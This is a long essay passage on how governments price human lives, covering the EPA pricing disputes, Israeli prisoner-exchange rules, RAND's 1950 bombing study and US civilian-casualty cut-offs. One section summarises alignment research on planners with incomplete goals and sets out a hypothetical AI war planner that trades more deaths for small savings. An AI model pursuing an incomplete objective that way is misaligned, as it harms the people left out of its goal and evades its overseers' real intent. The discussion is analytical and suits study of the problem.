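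The number was easy to campaign against. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* described protesters wearing stickers that offered a senior discount of 37%. Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, was then on a six-stop tour to hear from older Americans about environmental rules. Herz-Roiphe (2010), in *Is the Price Right?*, recounts that protesters came to each of the first five stops. At the last, in Baltimore on 7 May, Whitman said that the agency would not use age-adjusted analysis in its decisions and never had. Grist quoted Whitman as adding, "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life". The agency kept its standard method, which put the same price on every life.

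John Graham, the White House official who had championed the age adjustment, gave up the figure but defended the principle of counting years of life. In a memo of 30 May, he told agencies that recent data did not support the adjustment. The adjustment was based on a 1982 British survey, and the research group Resources for the Future could not replicate the result in a 2002 study, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*.

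By then Senator Joe Lieberman had written to Graham to ask how much the life of a person over 70 would now count for, compared with a younger person's. His letter, printed in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), said that older Americans deserved to know exactly what they were worth to the administration. Any figure below equality would have restarted the scandal, which gave officials a strong reason not to state one.

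Still, the protesters had objected only to an unequal price, and the practice of pricing lives continued for more than twenty years. Then in January 2026 the EPA finalised a rule for fossil-fuel power plant turbines without putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses it would prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this a major break from precedent and from the agency's own 2024 proposal. The decision covered two pollutants and did not abolish the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation still publishes.

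The EPA's stated reason was uncertainty. In an analysis quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*, the agency argued that the effects had become harder to estimate as emissions fell. It said it would keep quantifying emissions until it trusted its models enough to put money values on the effects. Lee Zeldin, the head of the agency, replied to critics that the EPA would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026). But emissions figures don't measure deaths, and they can't be compared directly with the cost of a filter.

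This time the critics wanted the agency to restore the price. A lawyer for the environmental group Environmental Defense Fund accused the agency of recklessly refusing to place any value on the health of millions of people, and Viscusi warned of a "devastating impact" on environmental regulation, as Planet Detroit reported. Business groups had long had the opposite complaint. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) told the *New York Times* that, in their view, the government gave too much weight to the benefits of cutting fine particles when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury.

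Organised groups attack whatever makes the protection they want look less worthwhile, whether that is a low price or a missing one. This explains the disputes better than a simple public objection to pricing life, under which the 2003 figure should have caused no more anger than the standard one and people should have welcomed the 2026 decision. A missing price can also suit a government. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* explained that the 2026 rule weakened pollution limits, and a dollar figure for the deaths would have counted against the rule. In war, too, some people might defend a high published price, such as soldiers' families who want better armour, but the minister would face trouble once the price ruled out a plan.

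Scholars still disagree about what the 2003 outcry meant. Banzhaf sets out two readings. The sociologist Marion Fourcade argues that economists are one voice among many, and that the public may reject pricing as demeaning. Viscusi replies that a money value gets health considered, because analysts tend to ignore whatever they have not priced. The economist Trudy Ann Cameron suggests that the name is at fault, because people hear "value" as worth and "life" as a person's life. She would speak instead of willingness to swap money for "microrisks". That change might calm a dispute over air pollution, but it would do little to calm one over a landing that is expected to kill 400 people.

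### Avoiding the thought

Leaders may also leave the exchange rate unstated because they have never worked it out. Fiske and Tetlock give two reasons why a person might not. It is hard to judge how much of one value to give up for another without experience or a cultural standard, and seriously making the comparison threatens people's idea of themselves as moral beings.

Economists find the first reason odd because, as *Coping With Trade-Offs* (Tetlock, 2000) acknowledges, people weigh one good against another whenever they shop at a supermarket. But supermarket goods have price labels, and shoppers return every week to correct their mistakes. A head of government weighing lives has no such labels and may order only one landing in a career.

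The political scientist Robert Jervis describes how leaders avoid the second kind of discomfort. According to *The Limits of Intelligence*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his argument, presidents need to sell their policies and to sleep at night. Both are easier if one policy is clearly best and would lead to fewer deaths than any alternative. So they try to convince the public and themselves that their policy is better in every way, though this is rarely true. Lyndon Johnson did not welcome the CIA's judgement that other countries would not fall to communism even if South Vietnam did, because it undercut the reason for fighting there.

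In the port example, a minister who leans towards plan B would come to doubt that plan C really saves 250 people, reasoning that the extra weeks of waiting might let the enemy dig in. If the minister ends up believing that C would kill as many people as B, he or she can choose B because it is cheaper, without needing or stating an exchange rate.

Jervis offers the political and the psychological motive together, and they are hard to separate. Whitman's remark about not pricing lives raises the same difficulty. Whitman headed an agency that routinely priced them, and may have been tactfully evading the point or may have sincerely believed that a statistical value is not the price of a life. Leaders also have a practical reason to appear more certain than they are. Jervis argues that a leader's doubts can spread down the ranks and doom a policy before it starts.

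### Keeping the rate from an enemy

An enemy who knows the exchange rate can use it against the government. Suppose the government values a death at $10m and the port at $8.5bn, and plan B beats plan E, which leaves the port alone, by $1.5bn, or 150 deaths. An enemy who knows both values can make the attack not worthwhile by raising the expected toll by just over 150 deaths, either by digging in more guns or by moving civilians next to the docks. Similarly, a hostage-taker who knows the most a government would pay has no reason to accept less.

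Israeli officials gave this reason themselves. In July 2008, Israel exchanged Samir Kuntar, four Hezbollah fighters and the bodies of nearly 200 Lebanese and Palestinians for the bodies of two of its soldiers. Ehud Barak, then defence minister, set up a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to write rules for such deals. The Jerusalem Post reported that the government held back the committee's recommendations until it had recovered another soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom it exchanged for 1,027 prisoners in October 2011.

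The committee delivered its report in January 2012, and the government classified it. According to an explanation Ynet quoted at the time, secrecy was integral to the recommendations because the authors did not want to inform hostile elements. In 2018, a campaign group asked a court to unseal the report. The chief military censor objected that publication could delay the return of the Israelis then held in Gaza and force the country to pay a "steeper price" (Harel 2018, *IDF warns*).

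Details of the committee's secret report reached the press. Ynet's *Conclusions stashed away* reported that the committee would exchange roughly six to ten living prisoners for two living Israelis and two soldiers' bodies. Ynet's *New coordinator supports, while PM delays Shamgar report on captives* described rules that would allow only a handful of prisoners in exchange and would trade remains only for remains. Hamas did not need the report to learn how many prisoners Israel might release, since it had already received 1,027 for one soldier.

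The strategic argument can also support publishing the exchange rate. A government willing to release many prisoners should hide it, but one resolved to release few gains by saying so, provided the kidnappers believe it. A ceiling of ten prisoners can discourage kidnappers only if they know about it. This is the reason for writing the ceiling into law, a possibility that Benjamin Netanyahu raised again after the exchanges of 2025, according to All Israel News' *PM Netanyahu raises possibility of limiting future hostages-for-terrorists exchanges by law*. Such a law would be hard to make credible, because the government would be under great pressure to change it with a named soldier in a cell and the family on television.

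Strategy less easily explains what happened inside the government. The State Comptroller of Israel's *The Prime Minister's Office Engagement with the Coordinator for Captives* (2023) records that the security cabinet heard the recommendations in June 2014, and that the prime minister and the official in charge of captives both wanted another discussion. The auditors found no record of any further discussion, and no decision in the decade after the committee reported. The cabinet could have adopted the rules in secret, so fear of informing Hamas hardly explains why it made no decision.

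### Agreeing on a plan but not on a price

A cabinet may set no exchange rate because its members can agree on everything except the rate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement when people settle on an outcome but leave the reasons or the general principle open.

Suppose the port decision needs the votes of three ministers. The first would pay $6m to avoid a death and the second would pay $15m. The third won't name a sum but thinks plan A is reckless and plan C is unaffordable. All three vote for plan B, which is the best plan at any rate between $4m and $20m. If the prime minister first asked them to agree on a rate, the first two would argue and the third might resign. A stated rate would also bind them later. If the next operation could avoid deaths at $10m each, the second minister would want to pay and the first would not, so both have a reason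 to fight over the rate now.

The end of the 2003 dispute looks much like such a bargain. Whitman and Graham both dropped the age adjustment, but Whitman ruled out age-adjusted analysis altogether, while Graham blamed an outdated study and continued to defend the approach. They could agree to drop it as long as nobody made them agree on why. Lieberman's letter tried to force that agreement by quoting their statements side by side.

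But numbers can also hold a coalition together. Banzhaf cites the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that cost-benefit analysis spread because it offered a way to mediate political conflicts. Rivals who distrust each other's judgement may prefer a formula to a fight over every project. A formula probably works better for a long series of dams or road schemes, where everyone wins some of the time, than for a single landing that kills hundreds of people.

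### Telling the reasons apart

The five reasons lead to different predictions about what a leader would do away from the public.

| Reason for silence | Would the leader tell a trusted planner in private? | Would the leader write the rate in a secret file? | What should loosen the silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters would punish it | Yes | Only if a leak is unlikely | No election left to fight |
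| The leader avoids the thought | No | No | Practice with specific choices |
| An enemy would exploit it | Yes | Yes, if the file is safe | The end of the conflict |
| A court could use it | Yes | No | Legal protection for the file |
| Colleagues would split over it | One minister might, but the cabinet could not | Only as one minister's view | Rule by one party or one person |

The existing evidence distinguishes some of these reasons. Secrecy from an enemy can't fully explain the Israeli case, because ministers left the rules undecided even in private. They may have feared the families and the voters, disliked the choice, disagreed with each other, or wanted to keep their options open for the next captive. The juror experiments show that a written price can be costly in court even when the analysis is sound, but they concern companies, and nobody has shown that legal risk keeps ministers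 from naming a rate. The record of American regulation counts against the strongest forms of the first two reasons, because it shows that officials can think about a price for life and publish one for decades, at least when the risks are small and nobody knows who will die.

Fear and avoidance are the hardest reasons to tell apart, since both produce a leader who says in public that life has no price. Declassified cabinet minutes could help. If fear is the main reason, the minutes should contain rates that ministers mentioned in confidence but denied in public. If avoidance is, they should contain no rates, and casualty estimates should drift in favour of the plan the leader already preferred. Rulers who face no elections should also speak more freely than democratic leaders if voters are the obstacle, but not if the taboo is their own. The difference matters to a planner because a frightened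 principal could answer a confidential question about the rate, while one who has avoided the thought would have to work out an answer first.

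## What happens when a planner leaves lives out of the calculation?

If leaders will not say how to weigh lives against other goals, a planner can leave lives out and optimise the rest. The RAND Corporation did this in a study of nuclear bombing finished in 1950. The study recommended an attack that would have killed large numbers of American aircrew. The US Air Force, which had asked for the study, was furious.

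### The bombing study of 1949–50

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent research organisation in 1948, funded largely by the Air Force. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes RAND's hope of building a "science of warfare" that would optimise the performance of the whole Air Force. John Williams, who headed the mathematicians, reasoned that because wartime analysts had succeeded with small, isolated problems, their methods might work on war in general.

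In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. According to Banzhaf, the Air Force then asked RAND to design a first strike, and a team under Edwin Paxson looked for the mix of bombers and bombs that would

maximise damage, subject to dollars ≤ budget and fissile material ≤ stock.

The budget covered buying, running and maintaining the force. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The team left crew deaths out of the problem, giving them zero weight, because there seemed to be no way to quantify them.

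Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. They used hundreds of equations to model fighters, logistics, procurement and bases, and simulated each encounter with the enemy as a game. The best option they found was to fill the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller aircraft, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. Soviet defences would shoot down a great many, but enough bombs would reach their targets.

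Many of the generals who read the study had been pilots. They objected to a plan that left crews' lives out of the calculation, and they also wanted the newer turbojet bombers that the study had rejected. According to Banzhaf, RAND had hoped to avoid valuing pilots' lives, but the Air Force insisted that it address the question.

### How much did the missing lives matter?

The odd recommendation came partly from the zero weight and partly from the study's assumption that the United States would get only one strike, so a crew that came home had no further use. In a longer campaign, even a planner who cares nothing for lives has a reason to protect crews. Over ten raids, a force that loses half its aircraft each time flies the equivalent of two full-strength raids, while one that loses a tenth flies about six and a half.

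The fixed stock of fissile material had the same effect. Once the team had used it up, they still had plenty of money for aircraft but could add no more bombs, so they bought decoys. In the study, every bomber also flew from North America, although the real war plans used forward bases for refuelling. Banzhaf notes that this too favoured propeller aircraft. Finally, the simulated duels predicted a kill ratio of 60%, although experience in the Second World War suggested that 2% was more realistic. That error may have exaggerated the danger to bombers and therefore the need for decoys.

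These assumptions help explain why cheap aircraft did well in the model. The zero weight on lives explains why heavy losses did not count against them. Nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately. RAND rushed out a second study by Edward Quade, Paxson's assistant, which covered only what type of bomber to buy, adopted the Air Force's attack plan and allowed for several strikes. Those changes made surviving crews useful, but we can't tell from them what a positive weight on lives alone would have done.

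The team did consider deaths outside its main model. It ran three other models, which respectively minimised the dollars spent, the tons of aircraft lost and the lives lost for each unit of damage. The last counted lives and ignored money, whereas the main model gave lives no value, and neither set an exchange rate between the two. Minimising lives lost per unit of damage also ignores the scale of an attack. Unless somebody fixes how much damage is needed, a raid that destroys one undefended depot and loses nobody scores better than any attack that could affect the war.

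The generals' reaction corrected the omission before it killed anyone, because the generals cared about the people left out. An atomic attack on the Soviet Union would also have killed a great many Soviet civilians, but Banzhaf's history records no complaint to RAND on their behalf. Depending on how the team measured damage, the civilians' deaths may even have counted as a gain.

### What RAND's economists proposed instead

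RAND became more modest. Edward Barlow, who led its next large project, on air defence, cut the proposal from about 100 pages, with a great deal of mathematics, to 16. He warned that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot yet quantify. Hounshell reports that RAND's researchers repeatedly ran into this "specification problem" of working out exactly what they were optimising and what they should be optimising. RAND's economists, who had a professional interest in missing prices, took up the problem.

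In a June 1950 memo, which Banzhaf quotes at length, Jack Hirshleifer compared the bombing problem to a firm maximising its profit. A firm measures both its sales and its costs in dollars, but a bombing study has no market prices for damage to the enemy or for lost crews. The cost of training a replacement gives a price of sorts, but Hirshleifer thought it too low. If a new crewman costs $10,000 to train and the Air Force would still rather lose $15,000 of equipment than lose the man, his life is worth at least $15,000 to it. The right figure is the value of the most equipment it would give up to save him. Hirshleifer admitted that this sounded cold-blooded, and that lives and dollars are in many respects incommensurable, "but unfortunately the planners must compare them".

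That argument shows that a rate exists, at least for anyone who would give up some equipment but not all of it, but it doesn't settle who should supply the rate. Six RAND economists, including Armen Alchian, Charles Hitch and Hirshleifer, addressed this question in a January 1951 paper, "What is the Best System?". They agreed that society will pay only so much to save a soldier's life, but thought that any figure analysts guessed would be very uncertain. Analysts could instead work out the efficient frontier between dollars and lives and let the Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff pick a point on it.

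Picking a point on the frontier implies a shadow price for lives, as the economics blog Conversable Economist points out, because generals with a limited budget will usually accept more deaths than the lowest possible number. Alchian and colleagues also saw this, and wanted the rate of exchange between money and lives earlier, while engineers were still designing the bombers. They thought this was probably impossible for the bombing study, but argued that analysts should avoid presenting only a frontier wherever they could, because a frontier gives the weakest possible ranking of the options.

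Suppose two teams of engineers are designing a bomber, and neither has been told how much to spend to save a life. One team can add armour that saves ten crewmen for $5m, and the other can add a better escape hatch that saves ten for $1m. If the first team is willing to spend $500,000 per life and the second is unwilling to spend $100,000, the bomber gets the armour and not the hatch. Adding only the hatch would have saved as many men for $4m less, but generals who see only finished bombers may never learn that this option existed. A common rate, even a rough one, would have kept the two teams consistent if they had been given it while they were designing the bomber.

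Nine years later Hitch was more cautious. In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, Hitch and McKean (1960) discussed a bomber force whose cheapest version, even counting the cost of recruiting and training replacements, loses more lives than a more expensive one. In the passages that Banzhaf quotes, they object to those deaths partly because heavy losses hurt morale, but also because "we are interested in lives for their own sake". They considered pricing lives from past decisions, court awards, lost earnings or the cost of saving lives elsewhere, and concluded that none was valid in general. They preferred to show the frontier and leave the choice to others.

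The two positions are similar, and Hitch put his name to both. Both left the decision to the Air Force or its political superiors. They differed on whether an analyst should press for the rate in advance or wait for a choice to reveal it. Waiting is more respectful of the person who has to answer for the deaths. It works well when the frontier has three plans on it, but less well when hundreds of design decisions have already determined what those plans are.

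Before Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", economists writing about public projects had mostly asked what a life was worth to the government. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and Schelling's student, tried in a 1963 dissertation to infer the value the Air Force placed on a pilot's life from what it spent on saving pilots. Schelling, who had spent a year at RAND in 1958–59 with Hitch as his host, called the worth of a human life too "awesome" a question for an economist. He asked instead what it is worth to make death slightly less likely, and said that the people to ask were those who might die. People already answer that question when they accept a dangerous job for extra pay.

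This let economists discuss small risks to many people instead of the death of a particular person. *Category Archives*, an online collection of Schelling quotations, includes the essay's best-known contrast. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, many people will mail small donations. But if Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, few people will give money.

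Schelling's answer suited agencies that regulate roads and air, and it became the value of a statistical life. It was much less useful to the generals whose complaint had started the search. Banzhaf observes that a commander like Curtis LeMay would certainly consider casualties when planning a raid, but would hardly weight them by what his men would pay to be safer. He would use his own judgement to weigh them against the damage to the enemy. Replacing the commander's valuation with the crews' own is morally defensible, but it still doesn't show how many casualties the commander would accept for a given amount of damage.

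### Zero weight and infinite weight

In the port example, leaving lives out sets the weight *w* to zero, so the planner picks plan A, which costs $2bn and leads to 900 expected deaths. It would pick A even if plan B cost only one dollar more than A and saved the same 500 people.

Leaving out lives also affects whether the planner recommends attacking at all. Plan A costs $1.5bn more than plan E, which leaves the port alone, so a planner that gives deaths no weight recommends an attack whenever the port is worth more than $1.5bn. A principal who counts a death at $10m would attack only if the port were worth more than $7bn, and would then use plan B. If the port is worth between $1.5bn and $7bn, the planner recommends attacking when this principal would not want any attack.

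Taken literally, a minister's statement that life has no price means setting *w* to infinity. The planner would then choose plan C among the plans that take the port, and no operation at all once plan E is allowed. No government fights wars on that basis, so an infinite weight is as poor a guide as zero to what the minister wants.

A weight of zero on lives is easier to choose by accident than an infinite one. An infinite weight produces an obviously useless answer, which somebody will fix, but a weight of zero produces a detailed, affordable plan that takes the port. Nobody even has to decide on zero, because leaving lives off the list of goals has the same effect.

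### A theorem about unlisted goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about planners that work from an incomplete list of what matters. They describe the world by *L* attributes, and the principal's utility, *U*, rises with each one. For the port, the attributes might be money unspent, ground gained, soldiers alive and civilians alive. Resources are limited, so the state of the world, *s*, must satisfy a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

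The planner receives a goal that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes. Its score rises as any covered attribute increases, and the planner keeps changing the world until the score is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor. Suppose that "soldiers alive" is unlisted and still above its floor. The planner can give up a few soldiers, which frees some resources, and use those to save a little more money. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the old state was not final. The same argument applies until there are no soldiers left to give up. This happens even if the planner has no hostility to soldiers, as long as it has some way to turn their safety into something on its list.

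Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an unlisted attribute to its floor may do no harm, since the floor of some attributes is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as *u* must be compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If and only if this condition holds, then for any *u* and any list of attributes, an unlisted attribute with a low enough floor guarantees that the planner ends up at *u* or below.

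Diminishing returns are the main thing that makes the condition true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from it for each unit of resources it uses:

sensitivity = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*).

The planner keeps giving up unlisted things that the principal wants badly to get more of the listed things that the principal hardly wants any more. This happens whenever three conditions hold: *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, increasing an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the sensitivity of every attribute never rises as the attribute increases and eventually falls to zero.

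The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system only the first two as goals. At first the designers are better off. Then their utility levels out and falls quickly, while the system's score continues to rise. The same happens with every other pair of goals they could have chosen. A short trial of a planner with an incomplete goal may therefore show only the early period, when the designers' utility and the system's score both rise.

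### Where the theorem fails in war

A planner told only to save money and take the port would not sacrifice the entire landing force, because it needs surviving soldiers to take the port. The theorem implies that it would, but only by assuming that giving up one attribute always frees resources for another. Beyond some point, losing more soldiers makes the operation fail or cost more. Soldiers' usefulness therefore gives them some protection, as it did for crews after RAND allowed for more than one strike. Civilians in the port get less protection, because warnings, slower advances and more accurate weapons all cost money, and a planner that doesn't count civilian deaths has little reason to pay for them.

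The loss also has a limit. If 20,000 soldiers land, at most 20,000 can die, which at $10m a death is a loss of $200bn. That would be a catastrophe, but the second theorem's conclusion that harm can be unlimited depends on there being no limit to how bad the worst outcome can be.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that one way to avoid this result is to forbid the planner to alter anything unlisted, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the unlisted attributes are many and unknown. In war, everyone knows that lives are missing from the list, but no plan can leave them unaffected, and even plan E has 50 expected deaths. The planner could instead hold deaths at some accepted level, but the principal would have to name that level.

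Another way is to let the principal revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the planner off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the planner destroys a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once. The result improves if the planner is efficient, meaning it gives up nothing without getting something listed in return. The principal can then list the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, let the planner make small improvements, and revise the list before the planner goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step leaves the principal better off, as long as the planner changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. In theory, combining regular revision with the ban on touching unlisted attributes leads to the best possible state.

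This resembles what a good military staff does. A minister looks at plan A, says that 900 deaths are too many, and the staff return with plan B. The method suits planning better than fighting, because there is often no time to consult the minister during a battle. It also still needs an exchange rate between money and lives if both are on the list, because the goal in the model contains the principal's own rates between all the listed attributes.

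### Why a stronger planner makes the omission worse

Human staff who leave deaths out of their calculations still know about them, and would never draft some plans. An AI planner that searches more widely won't exclude those plans unless somebody makes it do so. Suppose the port planner gives deaths a weight of zero and can search for cheaper versions of the landing. The figures for plans F and G are invented, like those for A.

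| Plans searched | Cheapest plan that takes the port | Money | Expected deaths | Total at $10m a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | $2bn | 900 | $11bn |
| 400 | F | $1.8bn | 1,600 | $17.8bn |
| 400,000 | G | $1.7bn | 3,000 | $31.7bn |

Each step lowers the cost of the operation, which is all the planner measures, and by the end the cost has fallen by 15%. For a principal who counts a death at $10m, the result is nearly three times as bad. The savings for each extra death also shrink steadily, from about $286,000 in the move from A to F to about $71,000 in the move from F to G. A weak planner stops at A because it never finds the others.

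The example suggests that even a bad weight on deaths is much better than none. At $300,000 a death, a small fraction of the figure American transport officials use, the planner would reject both F and G and stay with A. It would still not choose plan B, which this principal prefers, but it would avoid the trades that almost any principal would refuse.

But a low weight is no protection if the main goal is wrong. RAND's planners maximised damage, which is a means of winning a war, not its purpose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either stay where it earns a small reward for a means or move on to the real goal, which brings one large reward and then a long wait. Because the system maximises its average reward over time, even a small reward for the means can lead it to stay there permanently. By the same logic, a planner that earns credit for each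 day's damage could favour continuing a war over ending it. This error could not arise in RAND's plan for a single strike, but it could in a campaign of many strikes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason to worry about capable planners. They study goals that depend only on outcomes, and find conditions under which almost any such goal leads to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and an incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

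The argument about incompetence fits war badly, because random orders to an artillery brigade are not safe and bad generals have killed many of their own soldiers. It applies better to a planner that produces a document, because a weak system writes something close to what the staff would have written, and an officer can discard it.

Marklund and colleagues also measure how much information a designer would have to supply to make a goal safe, and argue that it is impractically large. If so, naming an exchange rate repairs one omission but leaves others, such as the treatment of prisoners or hunger in the city after the battle. Their result does not cover goals that judge actions directly, for instance by rewarding a system for doing what human officers would do. Like the officers, such a planner would tend not to draft plan G. It would also be less likely to find a plan that is cheaper than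 B and kills fewer people, and finding such plans is the best reason to want a strong planner.

The Air Force could see that many crews would die under RAND's plan, and it objected. A planner that saves money by dropping one precaution at a time, such as an escort or a hospital ship, might cause as many deaths with a plan that looks normal.

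## What happened when armed forces wrote down a number?

RAND's planners gave lives no weight. After 2001, American commanders instead wrote down how many civilian deaths an officer could accept in one strike without asking a superior. The Israeli military issued its own numbers in October 2023. Neither military's numbers put a value on a life. They restrained officers who would otherwise have accepted more deaths, and gave permission to those who would have accepted fewer.

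### How a casualty cut-off value works

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must refer a strike to higher authority. Adams (2017), an American major writing in the Harvard National Security Journal, defines the US version as the maximum number of possible civilian and noncombatant casualties within a decision-maker's authority for each strike. An officer applies it in three steps.

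1. Staff estimate how many civilians the strike will kill, given the weapon, the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be there.
2. The officer compares the estimate with the number that superiors have set for that kind of target, in that place and at that stage of the war.
3. If the estimate is no higher than the number, the officer may approve the strike. If it is higher, the officer must ask a superior. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, lists the possible superiors as the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary and the president.

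Whoever approves the strike must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. A former senior military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* called the cut-off "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", rather than whether anyone can. In the same article, Geoffrey Corn, another former military lawyer, said that no table in law or doctrine says a tank is worth two civilian casualties or a command post five.

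Suppose the commander attacking the port sets a cut-off of five. An officer can approve a strike on a supply truck that will probably kill five civilians, but must refer a strike on the enemy's headquarters to a superior if it will probably kill six. The headquarters may be worth far more than the truck, so the cut-off can't be a price. It doesn't limit total deaths either, because eighty strikes that each kill five civilians would kill 400 without any of the strikes needing a superior's approval.

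The number gives a planner no reason to prefer fewer deaths below the cut-off. A planner told only to do as much damage as possible with at most five deaths per strike would give those five deaths zero weight, as RAND did with aircrew. Officers are not supposed to do this, because the law separately requires them to take feasible precautions.

We can infer something about exchange rates from the cut-off. A government that lets officers risk killing 30 civilians for one target presumably thinks some such strikes are worth 30 deaths. The cut-off doesn't limit how many deaths the government would accept, because a superior can approve more. For the same reason, a cut-off of zero doesn't mean that the government gives civilian lives infinite weight.

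It is hard to learn much more from the cut-off, because it also depends on how useful a second opinion is. Asking a superior takes time, and the target may escape. So a commander who values civilian lives as much as before still has reason to raise the cut-off when targets move quickly or subordinates have earned more trust. Comparing two kinds of target in the same war is more informative, since delay and trust may be similar for both. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the cut-off was 30 for a target like Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level enemy commander.

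### The American numbers, 2001 to 2018

Gersten, who was in charge of the Predator operations cell, traces the American numbers to a missed chance to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found Omar in Kandahar. According to Gersten, a lawyer at the Florida headquarters of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, said that the four people around Omar were civilians and forbade the shot. Gersten was sure that they were bodyguards but could not prove it. Omar drove away, and the Americans lost him.

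Several months later, Central Command held a conference to settle on numbers in advance. Gersten said that the main purpose was to deal with lawyers and other "second guessers". If the cut-off was six and there were four people near the target, the commander could fire and the lawyer would have to stand down. By his account, the number was meant from the start to permit strikes. But he was only one participant, speaking some twenty years later, and he had been on the losing side of the argument over Omar. The lawyers may have seen the same number as a limit.

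Published figures for later wars differ, partly because commanders set different numbers for different targets, areas and kinds of force. Military Times and BuzzFeed News relied largely on unnamed officials, though BuzzFeed News took the 2003 figure from documents released by WikiLeaks.

| Campaign | Reported cut-off | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, BuzzFeed News |
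| Iraq, troop surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, troop surge of 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times (9), BuzzFeed News (1) |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |

The zero affected which targets commanders would attack. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in September 2014, American officers located seven buildings in Raqqa that Islamic State used as headquarters. A retired officer told Military Times that commanders put the buildings off limits, though they were lawful targets, because an attack would have hurt people nearby. The zero also gave investigators a standard for judging strikes. In March 2015 an American strike on a checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News reported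 that the military's own investigation found the strike had breached the threshold, which it wrote as "NCV = 0", after the initials of the American term.

The limit loosened in stages. In autumn 2015 the Pentagon gave the commander of the war, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, more authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians. Six defence officials described a sliding scale to Military Times. Officers could accept up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, which could be as small as a city block, and this allowance sometimes lasted only a few hours. The riskiest missions still went to the White House. Defense Daily dates the wider relaxation of the rules to the end of 2016.

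Even before then, a request to exceed the number seems to have been a formality, at least for Gersten. He described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. MacFarland, his immediate superior, never questioned him either.

If Gersten is right, his superiors never used the cut-off to stop a strike he requested. It may still have prevented some, because an officer who has to wake a general will ask only about strikes he can defend. Gersten's account covers only the requests he made. A record of every strike that officers considered and dropped would show how much the cut-off mattered, but nobody has published one.

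In 2018 the Pentagon removed the numbers from its doctrine. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not found them "either effective or useful". The evidence for that conclusion is unclear. Howard also said that it was generally not practical to measure how much one of the military's tools for estimating casualties reduced civilian deaths. The effect of a cut-off, which relies on those estimates, should be at least as hard to measure.

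### A limit on an unchecked estimate

Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later advised the Dutch peace organisation PAX, had a better argument against the numbers. He argued that a limit on predicted deaths is of little use if nobody can trust the prediction. He told Defense Daily that the military never compared the deaths it predicted with the deaths that followed, and that it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. In 2003 his own team had used old census figures to estimate how many people were near a target.

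Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, agreed that predicted and actual harm differed and said that the Pentagon could and should measure the gap. The DoD Inspector General (2021), the US Department of Defense's internal watchdog, audited Central Command and concluded that it had followed its procedures before strikes but needed to improve how it assessed and reported civilian casualties afterwards. Incomplete records made it harder to learn from mistakes.

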